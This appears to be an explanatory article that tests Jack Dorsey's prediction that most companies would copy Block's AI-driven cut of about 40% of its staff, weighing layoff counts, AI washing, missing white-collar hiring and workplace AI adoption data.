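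Sneh Hira, who had joined Afterpay in 2022, was laid off in February and described her job search in Business Insider on 18 November. Tech Times UK's *Laid-Off Block Worker Compares Job Hunt to Dating Apps* (2026) retold her account. She understood, as Dorsey had assured those leaving, that the decision was about the business and not necessarily about her work, but it still felt personal. "I felt rejected and, honestly, hurt," she said.

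Hira got interviews. The worst part was that some companies stopped replying after several rounds, when she had spent hours preparing, met many people and heard good things about her performance. She wondered what she had done wrong. Over time she became choosier, judging employers by their leadership, flexibility, pay and prospects.

One person's experience tells us little about what happened to the more than 4,000 people affected. Engineers who had spent two years working with AI agents may have been in demand, particularly at companies that wanted to copy Block. Others may have found that employers had also read Dorsey's letter and were unsure whether they needed to hire anyone for the job.

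## Have other companies followed, as Dorsey predicted?

By early December 2026, with less than twelve weeks left in the year that Dorsey's prediction covered, most companies had not made changes like Block's. Employers were blaming AI for many more layoffs than in 2025, and by November they included insurers and consumer goods makers as well as technology companies. But employers that blamed AI were still a small minority, and the overall US layoff rate was close to a historic low.

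### What would count as following Block?

Dorsey predicted that a majority of companies would "reach the same conclusion and make similar structural changes" by 26 February 2027. He was referring to his core thesis that AI tools have changed what it means to build and run a company, which Kurtenbach quoted the day after the letter. A company therefore counts only if it makes similar changes because it agrees with that thesis. Agreeing without changing anything would not count, nor would cutting two fifths of the staff because sales had collapsed.

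Most companies are too small to have much structure to change, so a fair test of his prediction would cover larger ones with many office workers, since AI tools like goose can do those workers' tasks. The United States has roughly 20,000 companies with at least 500 employees, so a majority would be more than 10,000.

"Similar" could mean a cut of about 40%, any layoff that a company attributes to AI, or a reorganisation around AI that may involve few layoffs.

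If Dorsey meant cuts on Block's scale, his forecast has failed. American employers laid off or dismissed 1.6 million people in September, about 1% of roughly 160 million jobs, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026). If companies with half of those jobs had cut 40% of their staff, 32 million people would have lost their jobs. At September's rate, employers lay off or dismiss about 19 million people a year for all reasons. The unemployment rate was still 4.1% in October, and the remaining twelve weeks are too short for cuts on that scale.

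### What other executives said

Several executives had expressed similar views before Dorsey's letter. Angelo recalled that Marc Benioff, the head of the business software company Salesforce, had said he "needs less heads" after cutting 4,000 customer support jobs as AI took over some of the work. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had said in 2025 that his company would probably need fewer people as AI automated tasks. In the weeks before the February cut, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, warned that widespread displacement of white-collar workers was a year to 18 months away.

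Dorsey was not alone in linking job cuts to AI, but these remarks can't show that anyone followed him. He also went further than Benioff, who spoke about one department, and Jassy, who spoke about the future.

Axios' *Dorsey's radical workforce reset may embolden CEOs* (2026) argued that investors' enthusiasm gave other CEOs permission, or even an incentive, to consider similar cuts. The economist Anton Korinek told Angelo that once a few companies had started, competition might push others to follow. A month after the cut, Morgan reported that Silicon Valley executives were predicting more mass layoffs. In August, according to Adams, Dorsey said that other businesses could replicate Block's strategy, which was a weaker claim than his February forecast.

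Other executives talked about AI more as a source of growth. At the October conference where Ahuja predicted that AI agents would appear on organisation charts, Heather Zorn, an Amazon vice president, said that revenue growth was the ultimate measure of AI's usefulness at work. Michelle Zatlyn, a co-founder of the internet services company Cloudflare, called agents "an extension of our team" and said that some of the best builders of new tools had turned up in unexpected places. Neither was answering Dorsey, and neither ruled out layoffs. But a company that wants more revenue can use the time AI saves to do more work with the same people, an option Dorsey didn't mention in his email to staff.

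Rogelberg quoted Shelagh Glaser, the finance chief of the chip-design software company Synopsys, as saying, "The cost for AI was pretty reasonable until it wasn't." If AI tools become more expensive, a company saves less by replacing people with them.

### Layoffs that companies attributed to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI between January and November 2026, 160% more than in the same months of 2025, according to a Chinese financial news report on Challenger's figures (中财网, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) gives the firm's totals for all reasons.

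| Period in 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| October | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| January to November | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

Employers attributed only about 5% of announced job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2025. That share later rose, partly because total announced cuts fell 41%, with government jobs accounting for more than half of the drop. But the number of cuts attributed to AI also more than doubled, so the reasons employers gave did change.

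The monthly figures, which rose 16-fold between October and November, vary far too much to reflect how well AI can do people's work. A few large employers can determine a month's total. In November, one of them was probably Procter & Gamble, the household goods maker, which said it planned to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer goods companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, announced 15,790. The company's plan may therefore account for most of the November cuts that employers attributed to AI.

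Unlike Block's plan, Procter & Gamble's covers only the part of the company that makes and delivers its products, and some of the automation is probably machinery in factories and warehouses. It will also take about four years. Dorsey had rejected such a gradual reduction because he thought it would destroy morale and trust.

中财网 reported that the insurer Allstate was also planning to cut staff through an AI efficiency programme. Insurance companies announced 5,711 job cuts in November, the most in any month on Challenger's records. Earlier in the year, large AI-related cuts had come mainly from technology companies, including Snapchat's owner, Snap, and the software company Atlassian.

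This spread to other industries supports Dorsey's forecast more than the total does. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said the companies now citing AI were tying it to "long-term plans for how the work gets done", according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). That sounds like the structural change Dorsey had in mind, though on a slower timetable.

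Job cuts also rose in Block's industry, financial technology, where companies announced 15,034 by the end of November, about three and a half times as many as a year earlier. If Challenger includes Block in this category, Block's February cut accounts for more than a quarter of them. The remaining 11,000 or so would still be more than twice the previous year's total, but they include cuts made for any reason, not only AI.

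The companies making these cuts are far from a majority. The 142,393 job cuts would average about 14 per company if spread across 10,000 larger companies. But a handful of companies cut thousands of jobs each, so far fewer than 10,000 must have made cuts.

Challenger may miss small layoffs that nobody announces, and other people count differently. Duarte (2025) counted more than 170,000 people affected by AI-related layoffs in 2026 in *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs*, a running tally that he updated that October. Challenger counted about 120,000 through September. Even the higher count would average only 17 people at each of the 10,000 companies. So the forecast is far from coming true, even if any layoff that a company blames on AI counts as "similar".

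### Why a company's stated reason is weak evidence

A company may blame AI for job cuts it would have made anyway, a practice known as AI washing, which Block was also suspected of. A company that honestly attributes cuts to AI may mean that AI already does the work, that managers expect it to do so soon, or that the company needs the money to pay for AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Andy Challenger's argument in April that money for some jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was doing the work. If a company dismisses 1,000 people to pay for data centres, it has cut jobs because of AI, but this doesn't show that a smaller team can do more.

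Counts based on companies' stated reasons can also be too low. Block mentioned "better tools" in its November notice to employees but did not use the term AI, so such a count could easily miss those cuts. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. Lichtenberg pointed out that this figure leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink because nobody replaces the people who leave.

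One way to judge an announcement is by whether it names the particular work that AI is changing. *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that Challenger's firm and the job-data company Lightcast recommended that employers name this work in their plans. Dorsey's letter to shareholders would do badly on this test, while Block's November notice would do better because it named departments and referred to routine tasks.

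Researchers can avoid relying on companies' explanations by comparing jobs in which people use AI heavily with jobs in which they don't. Edlich and Slok (2026) did this for 321 occupations in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, using records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude models. After 2023, real wage growth declined by 6.7% in the occupations with heavy AI use, but there was no detectable effect on employment. Their employer, the investment firm Apollo, published the study in July 2026, but the data end in 2025, so they show little about the effects of the models that Dorsey's team tried over the holidays and nothing about what companies did after his letter.

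Goldman Sachs has more recent evidence that AI is affecting employment. Outside manufacturing, industries that used more AI had weaker job growth and higher unemployment. In June the bank estimated that AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. But some of the industries that adopted AI fastest, such as software, had also hired heavily during the pandemic, so it is hard to separate the effect of AI from the effect of that earlier hiring.

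### How many people are employers laying off?

Each month the Labor Department asks a sample of employers how many people they laid off or dismissed, whatever the reason. In *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, Irwin (2026) reported that the rate of layoffs and dismissals was 1% of jobs in October, near its historic low.

Employers attributed an average of about 13,000 job cuts a month to AI in 2026, less than 1% of the 1.6 million layoffs and dismissals in September. Even the record 38,579 in May would be about 2.4% of that number. The comparison is rough because Challenger counts planned cuts, some of which will take years, while the Labor Department counts people who have already lost their jobs. The national rate can also stay low despite heavy losses in a few occupations, such as graphic design or customer service. But if most large companies had been making even modest layoffs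 because of AI, the national rate should have risen.

The job market looked weaker by the end of the year. American payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, although forecasters had expected a rise of 90,000. One month's preliminary figure is weak evidence, and it doesn't show whether AI contributed to the fall.

### Jobs that companies never filled

Companies can also shrink without dismissing anyone. In *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and the nonprofit RAISE US calculated that the country would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs if the number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. The actual number was about 31.9 million, or 1.5 million fewer.

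The researchers found that the missing workers were mostly "not being hired in the first place" rather than losing their jobs, as quoted by Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*. This would explain how white-collar employment could fall by about 700,000 from April 2023 while layoffs stayed low. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period.

If AI is behind the shortfall, many companies may have accepted part of Dorsey's argument and acted on it quietly. A manager who finds that five people with AI tools can do the work of six might not replace the next person who leaves. This avoids severance and does less harm to morale than a layoff. The lost job would not appear in Challenger's count or the official layoff rate.

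The timing fits Dorsey's forecast poorly, however. White-collar employment began to fall in the spring of 2023, almost three years before the letter. ChatGPT was only a few months old then and goose did not exist, so AI can hardly have caused much of the early decline. The researchers mentioned higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes, and Dorsey admitted that the end of the boom had affected Block. The size of the gap also depends on assuming that white-collar jobs would otherwise have kept growing at the old pace.

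RAISE US was founded to help workers cope with AI's effects, so it has a reason to take them seriously. Its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). The RAISE US report is nonetheless cautious about the cause.

The evidence about people starting their careers points more clearly to AI. In the year to June, the entry-level share of job advertisements in industries where AI use is widespread was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates whose subjects were most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying industries.

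Some of these jobs may be coming back. Employers had 162,000 more openings in finance and insurance in October than in September, and 108,000 more in professional and business services, Irwin reported. Openings in the rest of the economy fell slightly. But the rate of hiring had not risen.

The missing jobs suggest that employers have become more reluctant to hire office workers, particularly young ones, and that AI is probably one reason. The shortfall is about 4.5% of the white-collar jobs that would exist if the old trend had continued, which is proportionally much smaller than Block's cut of more than 40% of its staff in one day.

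### Reorganising around AI

Dorsey's forecast is most likely to be right if "similar structural changes" means reorganising around AI, with or without large layoffs. A company has to use AI before it can reorganise around it. The Census Bureau asks employers whether they use AI, and by Goldman Sachs's latest count, 25.0% of American workplaces used it in some part of their business.

The share of employers that expected to be using AI within six months was probably 28.2%, including those that already used it. Lichtenberg wrote that "another 28.2%" expected to, which would bring the total to more than half by the spring of 2027. But actual use was 2.3 percentage points higher than employers had predicted six months earlier, so their earlier prediction must have been about 22.7%. It is plausible that expected use rose from there to 28.2%, but not that it suddenly doubled. Most workplaces will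 therefore probably not be using AI when Dorsey's year ends.

Larger workplaces are further ahead. More than half of those with over 250 employees expected to be using AI within six months, and use in computing and publishing was already above 60%. A majority of large companies may well use AI by February, but Dorsey predicted much more than that. An office that drafts advertisements with a chatbot counts as using AI. Dorsey had complained that most of the industry was adding AI to the existing organisation instead of rebuilding around it, and the census figure includes companies doing either.

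Companies that go further may not need to shrink. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the accounting and consulting firm PwC had found the number of employees growing faster at companies that used AI heavily than at those least exposed to it. PwC said the companies gaining most from AI were redesigning how work got done. This doesn't prove that AI creates jobs, because successful companies may have more money for both AI and new staff. The heavy users of AI also seemed to be hiring fewer beginners. But if the pattern is right, many companies have changed their structure because of AI without accepting Dorsey's view that the team should be much smaller.

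Few companies seem to have gone as far as Block in changing who does what. In October Ahuja had heard of only "a couple" that listed AI agents on their organisation charts. Dorsey could still argue in February 2027 that most large companies had begun to reorganise around AI, but only by counting changes much smaller than the one he announced at Block.
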